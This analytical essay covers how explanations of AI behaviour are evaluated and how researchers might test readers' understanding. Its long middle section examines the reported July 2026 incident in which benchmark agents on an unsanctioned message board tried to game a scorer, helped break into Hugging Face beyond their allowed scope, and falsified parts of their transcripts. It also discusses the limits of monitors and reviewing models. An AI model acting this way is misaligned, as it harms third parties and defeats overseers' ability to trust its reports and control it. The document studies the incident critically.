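People's roles may be a poor guide to what they need. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI, and notes that even experts in the same subject differ in how much they know. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, experts found the examples hard to understand, and one participant said, "but I am a lawyer". *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?* (2025) found few links between people's mood, age or gender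 and the explanations they wanted, and warns against relying on inferred profiles.

Prior knowledge also predicted only some of people's responses in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where participants judged claims with the help of an AI system. Those who knew nothing about a claim rated an explanation of the system's verdict as more useful than no explanation. Familiarity with a claim otherwise made no significant difference to how participants judged the explanations or how much they agreed with the system.

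It therefore seems better to label each version by the question it answers and let readers choose. A tenant who is an engineer could then open the regulator's version, and a regulator with little time could read the tenant's first. Yan and colleagues already let users of their prototype select a level.

Few recent experiments compare groups directly. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes one in which only machine-learning experts gained a better understanding of how a system learned. The other participants prioritised a simpler model that imitated the whole system.

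*Mind the Prompt* (2026) tests explanations of task plans that a language model adapted for AI experts, domain experts and non-experts. Evaluators tried to identify the intended audience of each text:

| Intended audience | Identified correctly, construction | Identified correctly, agriculture |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 44% | 90% |
| Domain experts | 55% | 57% |
| Non-experts | 37% | 23% |

The texts for non-experts were the hardest to recognise in both cases, perhaps because they were still too technical. Language-model judges identified the audience of every XstrAI text, but their task was easier because they received all three versions of a case together and had to match each to a different audience.

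Readers can also recognise who a text is for without understanding it. A more useful experiment would split operators, regulators and tenants into three groups each, give each group a different version of the valve finding, and ask everyone what happens when one robot is off and when both are. If regulators understood the tenants' version as well as their own, writing separate versions might not be worth the risk that they contradict each other.

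## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: explaining what some 1,200 agents did

CEMA, AXIS and XstrAI were tested on cases their developers chose. In July 2026, after an incident that nobody had planned, OpenAI had to explain the behaviour of more than a thousand agents to the public.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many agents instead exchanged messages through a shared software service, which became their "message board". Hundreds of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some safeguards switched off.

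Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research, which published the same report on its own site. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own report.

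### What the investigators could see

OpenAI, which was explaining its own failure, had its system logs, the agents' transcripts and the records of the models' training. It could therefore study how the behaviour had developed during training, which METR could not. It also reviewed millions of past runs for similar behaviour and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

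METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each agent wrote before acting. The team could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the research model. OpenAI chose the dates the team could investigate, could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrases other excerpts in curly brackets and puts angle brackets around any part it was unsure how to interpret. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

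The team needed those credits because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), too long for three people to read. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although the same model had taken part in the incident. METR found that these analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description. One analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent played it down, pointing out that other agents on the message board had approved the change.

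The investigators also revised their account as they got more data. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they had a nearly complete set and learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a joint project, was an agent's name.

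### Counting agents and messages

METR's best-known finding is that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts come mainly from recorded actions, but each depends on how its terms are defined.

The figure of 1,200 agents closely matches the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for the message board's address. That search would presumably also find agents that only read the board. In the figure of 70,000, a file counts as one item even if an agent had to split it across hundreds of entries. METR's categories add up to about 75,000 messages and files for 7–13 July, including about 3,100 automatic log entries, so the published 70,000 is conservative.

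A language model identified the 700 by checking the transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly supported the attack, for example by searching the internet for exposed passwords. METR notes that some agents may have taken part only briefly. "Joined the attack" is therefore a safer description than "broke into Hugging Face".

The same 700 agents can also produce very different percentages:

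| Compared with | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched (at least tens of thousands) | At most about 3.5%, if there were 20,000 or more |
| Agents on the message board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Agents already on the board for four hours when the attack began (533) | Over 90% |

The first two figures follow from METR's counts, and METR reports the third. The agents on the board were not a typical sample, because most had a task that was impossible to solve as intended. A reader who sees only "over 90%" could therefore wrongly conclude that these models nearly always join an attack.

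Definitions matter even more for counts of interests or intentions. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other forms of cheating.

METR also checked whether its transcripts were complete. An analysis agent took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for another six. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This sample alone doesn't quite support that, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as 94.5%.

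### What were the agents looking for?

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into the target program. The agents on the board soon found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

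According to METR, the attack grew out of this mistake, and the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The evidence comes from the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. Analysis agents read these transcripts and tagged each agent with every motive that seemed to apply. They tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer, 89 with looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 with helping other agents. When the analysis agents had to pick one main motive for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

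OpenAI gives a different motive in its report, published the same day. It says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

METR's account is better supported for the agents that joined on 11 July, because it gives a sample and a breakdown. But the word "mainly" rests on a 60–30 split between two motives. METR says these motives were often hard to tell apart, and it did not have time to check the split in detail. An agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. The 100 agents also joined within an hour of one another, so their motives may not match those of the agents that started the search for Hugging Face passwords two days earlier.

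Written reasoning doesn't prove a motive, because the stated reason may be invented. Researchers could test METR's account by running the agents again in a sealed copy of the environment. They could tell one group only that Hugging Face had solutions, and another group only about the scorer. If METR is right, the second group should join the attack more often. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

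OpenAI does have stronger evidence about why agents started looking for a way to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. This is still only a correlation, and agents may also have worked longer on the unsolved tasks. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to use the board. Running the benchmark without the unsolved tasks would show how much difference they made.

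### What would have stopped it?

OpenAI makes several claims about safeguards that it didn't use in these tests. They sound alike, but the evidence behind them differs.

The best evidence is for the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It says that in preliminary experiments this rate "can drop" more than 100-fold with those instructions and software, which suggests a best case. The experiments are real interventions, but OpenAI doesn't name the models it tested, and by 25 July it had shut down the one that drove the incident.

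A safeguard that makes a single agent 100 times less likely to attack might also protect less well against a group. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 agents would attack without the safeguard, and 10 with it. Those 10 could still post what they found for others to use.

OpenAI also replayed recorded runs to a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, and reports that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A replay can show that the reviewer recognises an action, but not what the agents would have done after being stopped. If the reviewer blocks 95% of attempts at a step and 100 agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%.

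OpenAI makes the third claim with the most confidence and the least support. It writes that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but doesn't explain how it worked this out. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, a security tool had already alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents running ExploitGym and using an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

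| Claim | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Count | Text search of transcripts |
| About 700 joined the attack | Count | Recorded actions and reasoning, classified by a language model |
| They mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Motive | Written reasoning of 100 agents, classified by a language model |
| Product instructions and software can cut such attacks 100-fold | Counterfactual | New runs, preliminary |
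| A reviewing model would have flagged most dangerous actions | Counterfactual | Replays of recorded runs, preliminary |
| Monitoring would have raised the alarm a day earlier | Counterfactual | No method given |

Neither report estimates the removal effect of any single agent. For the agent that set up the main message board, the effect may be close to zero, as for either robot in the redundant pair, even though the board was central to the attack. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and without the main board's founder, they would probably have used that one or set up another.

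The agents' activity had already fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, because a large share of them, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, had stopped running by early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but it suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Without the earlier date, a reader would naturally assume that the lockout ended the attack.

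A fuller investigation would have to examine how the agents were trained. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### From the reports to the headlines

Even a short headline can add a claim. A hypothetical example is "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face". METR's estimate is "roughly 700", whereas "nearly" suggests an exact count just below 700. METR does use the word "coordinated", and the agents did divide up work and ask one another for permission, but the headline implies that all 700 coordinated the attack. METR's analysis identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators, and only 25 of the 100 agents in its sample were tagged as joining because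 of an assignment or a division of labour.

Fortune's story of 26 August (Fortune, 2026) kept the important qualification that OpenAI had limited the dates METR could examine. But it called the event a "rogue AI incident" and described the message board as "secret", while METR called the board "unsanctioned". "Secret" suggests that the agents were hiding the board from people. One agent did call it "covert" in its reasoning, but METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by humans. The agents were much more concerned with automated checks.

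"Rogue" can mean that the agents broke the rules, which they did, or that they had turned against OpenAI, which neither report claims. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) instead calls the attack accidental. It was accidental in the sense that OpenAI didn't intend it, but the agents' actions were not slips. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra".

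That sentence also contradicts an earlier story. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) used the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", explained that the agents were looking for answers to their test, and reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent. A reader could easily take that statement to mean that the agents didn't know their actions were forbidden, but an agent can knowingly do something forbidden to pass a test. METR later checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, but found that agents often recognised in writing that their actions were out of scope.

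CyberScoop also simplified the cause of the behaviour, writing in its headline that the "behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May". OpenAI's report supports the date, since agents were leaving one another messages during training that month. But on the causal link, OpenAI says only that training "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident to the model. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the model, but it didn't compare this model with one trained without such episodes.

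A retelling can also be clearer than the official version. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more directly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The alert of 27 June and the decision not to stop the run support the stronger wording.

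Official summaries also lose information. OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement, on 21 July, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which leaves out that OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's public summary of 26 August, states that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on METR's team, opened his summary with the agents' efforts "to trick the scorer into accepting cheats". Readers would assume that the scorer was rejecting the cheats, but the full report explains that it would have accepted them all along.

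Nobody seems to have tested what readers understood from any of these texts. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that plain language can make an inaccurate report easier to read but can't make it accurate, and that organisations should date their corrections so that readers can see what changed. A short account for the public could keep the main qualifications:

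"OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, some perhaps only briefly. Their written reasoning suggests that most wanted to find out how the test was scored, but nobody has confirmed this with an experiment. OpenAI has tried out some safeguards since, but it hasn't shown that they would have stopped this attack."

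### Can a program find the agent and the step?

METR's analysis agents could usually identify which agent had written a message, but it is much harder to work out which action caused a failure, even in small teams of agents.

The standard test is the Who&When benchmark. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. The benchmark contains logs of failed tasks from 127 teams of language-model agents. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step where a correct action by the agent would have made the task succeed. That definition is counterfactual, but the annotators applied it by reading the logs.

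The researchers asked language models to find the same agent and step. They tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly narrow the search to half of the remaining log. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

If a template turned the second result into sentences such as "The task failed because of agent 2's action at step 14", about six in seven of those sentences would give the wrong step, even if readers understood them well.

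Later methods do better by explicitly considering what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a language model infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a correction, and predict whether the team would then have succeeded. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from about 17% to 47% on teams assembled by a program, and from 12% to 29% on teams designed by people. The method doesn't run the corrected version, so the model's prediction can be wrong in the same ways as its reading of the log.

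*AgenTracer* (2025) produces training examples by rerunning failed tasks with individual steps corrected and by inserting errors into successful ones, so that the decisive step is known. A small model trained on these examples beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When by up to 18%. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing agent teams by 5% to 14%, which is evidence that the tracing was useful and not just plausible. All these results date from 2025, and newer models may be more accurate.

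The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain than anything in these benchmarks because the transcripts are far longer, hundreds of agents acted in parallel, and several often found the same thing independently. If two agents each start a message board, correcting only one of them still leaves the other's board, so there may be no single decisive step.

METR came closest to measuring influence by scoring messages. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how much each message changed what the agent reading it did next, and METR squared the ratings before adding them up. One reading rated 5 therefore counts as much as 25 readings rated 1. The scores helped the investigators decide what to look at, but they can't show what an agent would have done without the message. To find that out, someone would have to restart the agent from the same point without the message, and repeat the run often enough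 to separate the message's effect from chance.

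## Designing a test of understanding across groups of readers

Researchers seldom check what people understand from an explanation. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) tested explanations on people.

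The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms didn't include "user study", a common name for such a test, and the search missed any study mentioned only in a paper's main text. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 conference papers, in which one in five had an evaluation with users. Even at that rate, most explanations go untested, and some of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and in others, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought a method was explainable.

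Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. Programs can check an explanation without human participants, people can use it in a simplified task, or its intended users can use it in their real work. The two agents from the toy example are enough for a study at the second level, the simplified task.

Someone should check the texts for fidelity before any reader sees them. *Translating Legalese* (2023) compares expert-written and AI-generated summaries of court opinions. For that study, a legal professional read every generated summary and judged whether it was faithful to the court's arguments.

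### Three cases with known answers

Every reader gets three cases from a fictional building, each with two robots. In the first, either robot can close a valve alone, and in the second, it takes both to operate a floodgate. In the third, robot 1 clears most blockages from a drain alone but does worse when robot 2 is on. A study that used only the valve case couldn't distinguish readers who understood the text from readers who always assume that a second robot is a spare. The analyst simulates each set-up 200 times. A robot that is off is parked out of the way.

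| Successes in 200 simulated jobs | Valve | Floodgate | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only robot 1 on | 200 | 0 | 180 |
| Only robot 2 on | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Both robots on | 200 | 200 | 120 |

The researchers know the right answers because they build the cases. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* to test explanations of an agent's failures. They trained simulated robots to make coffee from made-up recipes, then moved, blocked or removed an object in each robot's surroundings.

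All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. They found the cause in 64.9% of cases with the extra images and 26.5% without them.

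The overall significance test treats each person's four answers as independent, but this hardly matters here. Even if each person had got all four answers right or all four wrong, the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors. The experiment involved single agents and images, so it provides little evidence about how to word a finding about a group of agents. But it shows that people without AI expertise can answer causal questions with known answers, and that such questions can show whether an explanation is more useful than the evidence alone.

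### Questions that follow from the analysis

Readers answer six questions about each case. The researchers take the answer key from the simulation results, whereas in the rescue-robot studies it came from the explanation itself.

| Topic | Question | Valve | Floodgate | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who mattered | Both robots are on. Switching off which one would cause more failures? | Neither | Either | Robot 1 |
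| Direction | Robot 1 is on. What does switching on robot 2 do to the chance of success? | Nothing | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Dependence | How do the robots affect each other? | Each can replace the other | Each needs the other | Robot 2 makes robot 1 less successful |
| Switching one off | You switch off robot 2 and park it out of the way. About how many of the next 100 jobs will succeed? | 100 | 0 | 90 |
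| Next step | A success earns 100 points, and each robot left on costs 30 points per job. Which robots do you leave on? | Either one | Both | Robot 1 |
| Limits | Which of these can the results not tell you? | What happens if a broken robot blocks the valve | What happens in a power cut | Why robot 1 does worse when robot 2 is on |

The right answer to each question changes from case to case, so a reader who always gives the same answer scores badly. The first five questions should also offer "the results don't say" as an option. Otherwise, only the last question would suggest that the analysis has limits.

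*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends questions of this kind. Its objective measures include asking people to predict an agent's next action, identify its goal, and say what would have to change for it to act differently. When people and agents work as a team, researchers can also measure how well the team completes its task.

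One definition of actionability is an explanation's ability to change what people do. This is too broad for the test in the building, because it would count a false explanation that persuades someone to switch off a robot at the floodgate. The score for the next-step question therefore depends on whether the reader chose a good action.

The average score on a test can be high even when readers fail most of the questions. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained programs to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

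| Explanation | Goals identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the program's training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards the program expected | 34.9% |
| Description of its next move | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced its next move | 22.5% |

The summary of rewards seems to help a little, but people did much better than chance on only one of the four goals, losing a life, which they identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. On the other three goals, they did about as well as chance. A study of the building should likewise report each of the six topics separately, because a reader could get the direction right from a minus sign without understanding how the robots depend on each other.

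### Why ratings can't replace the questions

Asking readers whether they understood may not be a reliable substitute for testing them, though it is quicker. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and of how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy. When people were given the description of the next move, those who were more confident in an answer were less likely to be right.

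Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared ratings with comprehension for summaries of medical research. They had a language model write six versions of each of 50 human-written summaries, and recruited 150 people without medical training. Readers rated the machine-written summaries about as highly as the human-written ones, apart from one version that they marked down for missing background. But they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries, even though standard readability formulas scored the machine-written ones as easier to read.

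Ratings sometimes rise with comprehension. In the same study, people who rated a summary higher also tended to score slightly better on the questions. The images that helped Singh and colleagues' participants find the cause of a failure also raised their satisfaction and trust. But *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised health summaries with 50 readers, found no correlation between ratings and comprehension (0.08 at most). A researcher who has only ratings therefore can't tell whether they reflect comprehension.

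Ratings are still worth collecting to check whether readers' beliefs about an explanation match how well it works. Gyevnar and Towers point out that the two should match, because people who are confidently wrong may be worse off than people who read nothing. A confidence question after each answer would show how often readers are confidently wrong.

### Five versions of the explanation

The study assigns readers at random to one of five arms. Everyone first learns what the robots look like and what each job is, and sees one recorded job with both robots on. After that, the arms differ.

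| Arm | What readers get |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing more |
| Raw results | The table of successes in 200 simulated jobs |
| Generated text | A short text that the system writes from the results |
| Expert text | A text of similar length that a specialist writes from the same results |
| Reversed text | The generated text with the robots' dependence the wrong way round, followed by a correction |

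*No explanation against raw results* shows whether the information from the analysis helps at all. Gyevnar and Towers recommend an arm without an explanation because people who know nothing may still do better or worse than random guessing. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, "survive" was the right answer to 100 questions, but people who saw only the next move chose it 144 times. They correctly identified that goal 46.5% of the time, partly because they favoured that answer.

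Comparing *raw results against generated text* isolates the effect of putting the results into words, provided that the text contains the facts needed for all six questions. For the drain, the text might begin, "Leave only robot 1 on. It cleared 180 of 200 blockages alone, but only 120 with robot 2 on." Readers of the text don't see the table, because the aim is to test whether the text can replace it.

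Comparing generated text with expert-written text tests the effect of the writer. Both writers have to work from the same facts, or the comparison can't separate the effect of wording from that of content. The machine-written medical summaries came from the scientific abstracts and may have included different facts from the human-written ones, so part of their disadvantage could be due to what they left out.

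The conditions differed in even more ways in the health-summary study by Chan and colleagues. In one condition, people read an expert-written summary. In the other, they asked a chatbot questions, and it then wrote a summary for them. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot's. Besides the chance to ask questions, the conditions differed in writer, length and style, and everyone read the expert summaries first. The researchers acknowledge that the gain may not be due to personalisation.

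Comparing *generated and reversed text* shows whether readers take their answers from the text. The reversed version swaps the accounts of the valve and the floodgate and says that robot 2 helps at the drain. MACIE's printed formula would make the valve and floodgate mistakes. If readers of the generated and reversed texts give the same answers, they are relying on common sense about robots and the quiz isn't testing the text. If their answers differ, the size of the difference measures the harm a sign error would do.

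After the first set of questions, these readers get a correction: "The account of the valve and floodgate was the wrong way round. Either robot can close the valve alone, but the floodgate needs both. At the drain, robot 2 gets in the way." Readers of the true text get a reminder of the same length instead. Both groups then answer a second set of questions. Any gap that remains between them is an effect of the false text that the correction didn't remove. The researchers would need ethical approval to mislead participants, even about a fictional building, and should explain the deception before anyone leaves.

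### How many readers?

Suppose 60% of readers answer a question correctly with the raw results, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75% with the generated text. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

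where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and d is the difference between them. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power: it is (1.96 + 0.84)². The square bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance. With these figures, n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.15², or about 150 people per arm.

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer people. About 23 people per arm would be enough to detect, on a single question, a gap as wide as the one in the coffee experiment (26.5% versus 64.9%). A study of that size would usually miss a gain of 15 points.

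Five arms of 150 people make 750 for each group of readers, or 2,250 for operators, regulators and tenants together. Testing four comparisons also makes at least one false positive more likely. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by four, which raises the number per arm to about 212. Alternatively, the researchers can choose one comparison beforehand, such as generated text against raw results, as the main test and treat the others as exploratory.

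Showing that the generated text is nearly as good as the expert's requires even more people. If both texts really lead to 75% correct answers, the researchers need about 295 people per arm to rule out a disadvantage of 10 percentage points or more.

### When one group gains and another doesn't

An average gain can also hide differences between groups. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compares summaries of low, medium and high complexity. Readers least familiar with a topic reported understanding the simplest machine-written version better than the most complex one, by 1.1 points. The average gap across all readers was 0.3 points, and readers who knew the topic best showed no reliable difference.

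Suppose the generated text raises tenants' scores from 60% to 75% but leaves operators' at 60%. The researchers must compare two gains, each of which is the difference between two percentages. Four percentages now contribute chance variation instead of two, so the term in square brackets in the formula grows from 0.4275 to 0.9075. The study therefore needs about 317 people in each of four cells (tenants and operators, with and without the text), or 1,268 in all.

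Only a direct comparison of the tenants' and operators' gains can support a claim that the text works better for one group than the other. Testing each group separately is not enough, because the tenants' gain could be significant while the operators' gain is almost as large and just misses significance.

### What repeated questions add

A study needs fewer people if each person answers several questions, but doubling the questions doesn't halve the number of people. Someone who reads carefully tends to get most questions right, so another answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from a new person would. If any two answers from one person have a correlation of ρ, a study that asks each person m questions needs [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m times as many people as a study that asks each person one.

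Deng and colleagues don't calculate ρ, but their published figures allow an estimate. The variance of their readers' total scores on six questions was about three times what it would be if the answers were unrelated, which implies a ρ of about 0.4. Most of their questions were very easy, so harder ones might give a different figure. The table shows the effect of a ρ of 0.4 and of a more favourable 0.2.

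| Questions per person | People per arm for a 15-point gain (ρ = 0.2 / 0.4) | Total for a 15-point difference between two groups' gains (ρ = 0.2 / 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 / 150 | 1,268 / 1,268 |
| 6 | 50 / 75 | 424 / 636 |
| 18 | 37 / 65 | 312 / 552 |

Going from one question to six halves the required size of the study, even at the higher correlation. Tripling the number of questions from six to 18 reduces it much less. The last row also underestimates the size needed, because answers about the same case are more closely related than answers about different cases. For example, a reader who misunderstands the text about the valve may get all six valve questions wrong.

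To analyse repeated answers, researchers often use a mixed-effects model, as Deng and colleagues did. For reader i and question j, a simple version is

log [p / (1 − p)] = baseline + text effect + difficulty of question j + ability of reader i,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The "mixed" refers to the two kinds of term. The model estimates the text effect as one fixed number, but treats readers' abilities as random draws from a population. This stops it from counting 18 answers from one good reader as 18 separate successes. To compare groups, the researchers add a term for each group and another for any extra effect that the text has on that group.

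The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds, and this scale can affect whether two groups appear to benefit equally. Suppose the share of readers who understand rises from 60% to 75% among tenants and from 85% to 92% among regulators. The odds double for tenants, from 1.5 to 3, and roughly double for regulators, so the model would show almost no difference between the groups, even though tenants gained 15 percentage points and regulators only 7. Percentage points are easier to interpret when deciding whom the text helps. The researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

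Extra readers can't make up for too few cases. If the only cases are a valve, a floodgate and a drain, the study shows how well people understand three texts. To judge the system that writes the texts, researchers need to test many findings and show each reader a few. The medical studies did this. Guo and colleagues drew on 50 research papers, and Chan and colleagues drew on 119 reviews and showed each participant six.

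The researchers should also recruit more people than the table suggests. Guo and colleagues collected 1,750 responses online, of which 1,346 were complete. For their stricter analyses, they dropped people who failed an attention check or were among the fastest or slowest quarter of respondents, which left 459. The time rule by itself removes about half of any sample, including careful people who read slowly.

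Checks on participants have to be the same in every arm and come before the explanation where possible. Towers and colleagues removed people who got both introductory questions about the task wrong. That is reasonable, because people who don't know what they are being asked can't show what they understood. But removing people who don't understand the explanation removes the failures that the study is meant to detect.

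### A pass mark set beforehand

A text can produce a significant gain and still not be good enough to publish. If it raises correct answers from 60% to 75%, a quarter of readers still get the question wrong. People who watched the video in the Ms. Pac-Man study did clearly better than guessing, yet they misidentified the goal almost half the time.

The protocol needs a pass mark, which the researchers should write down before collecting any data. Otherwise they could see a score of 71% and then set the mark at 70%. The mark should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A tenant who thinks that the valve needs both robots will worry unnecessarily, whereas an operator who thinks that the floodgate needs only one could flood the building.

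For operators, the rule could have two parts:

- At least 75% of all operators would answer the switching-off question correctly.
- At most 5% would leave too few robots on for the job to succeed.

Since the study tests only a sample, the whole 95% interval has to be above 75% for correct answers and below 5% for dangerous choices. With 150 operators, at least 123 (82%) have to answer correctly, and no more than two can make the dangerous choice. The 75% and 5% limits are examples, and people who would suffer from a flood should have a say in setting them.

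Each group has to pass separately. If 95% of regulators and 55% of tenants answer correctly, the average is 75%, but the text still fails because too few tenants understood it. The writers can then revise it and test it on new readers, since the original readers will have learned from the questions.

A pilot should come first, to find questions that are too hard or, like most of Deng and colleagues', too easy. Perhaps 30 people, some given no explanation and some given the expert text, would be enough to reveal most of these problems. A question that people answer well without an explanation doesn't test the explanation, and one that people answer badly after reading the expert text may be confusing.

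### Does a quiz only reward memory?

A reader can answer some questions by copying. If the text says "either robot can close the valve alone", she can pick "each can replace the other" without thinking about what it means. Gyevnar and Towers note that this is a particular problem for counterfactual explanations, which often contain the answer.

Readers should therefore keep the text in front of them, so that memory matters less, and some questions should ask them to work out what the findings imply but the text doesn't state. For example, they could be asked this about each job: "Robot 1 is being repaired on Monday and robot 2 on Tuesday. On which days can the job still succeed?" The answer is both days for the valve, neither for the floodgate and only Tuesday for the drain.

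The health-summary study included both kinds of question. A language model wrote ten questions per summary, some that needed only recall and others that needed more thought, and medical experts chose four. In the study by Guo and colleagues, readers answered multiple-choice questions better after reading the human-written medical summaries but did not recall significantly more from them, which suggests that people can understand a text better without remembering more of it. An operator who will have to act months later needs to remember the finding as well as understand it, so the researchers could ask operators the same questions again after a few weeks.

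Readers who do well on a quiz may still make poor decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people's performance on artificial tasks, such as predicting an AI system's output, did not predict how well they made real decisions with its help. Participants' trust and preferences did not predict their decision performance either.

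The next-step question partly meets this objection because it pays people for their choices. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. They asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon from 19 goals that couldn't all fit, such as shopping or taking the children to a match. Each goal was worth points, and better plans earned a larger bonus. A planning program explained which goals conflicted. For 65 people, the explanations came from templates that answered a fixed list of questions, while the other 66 could question a language model in their own words.

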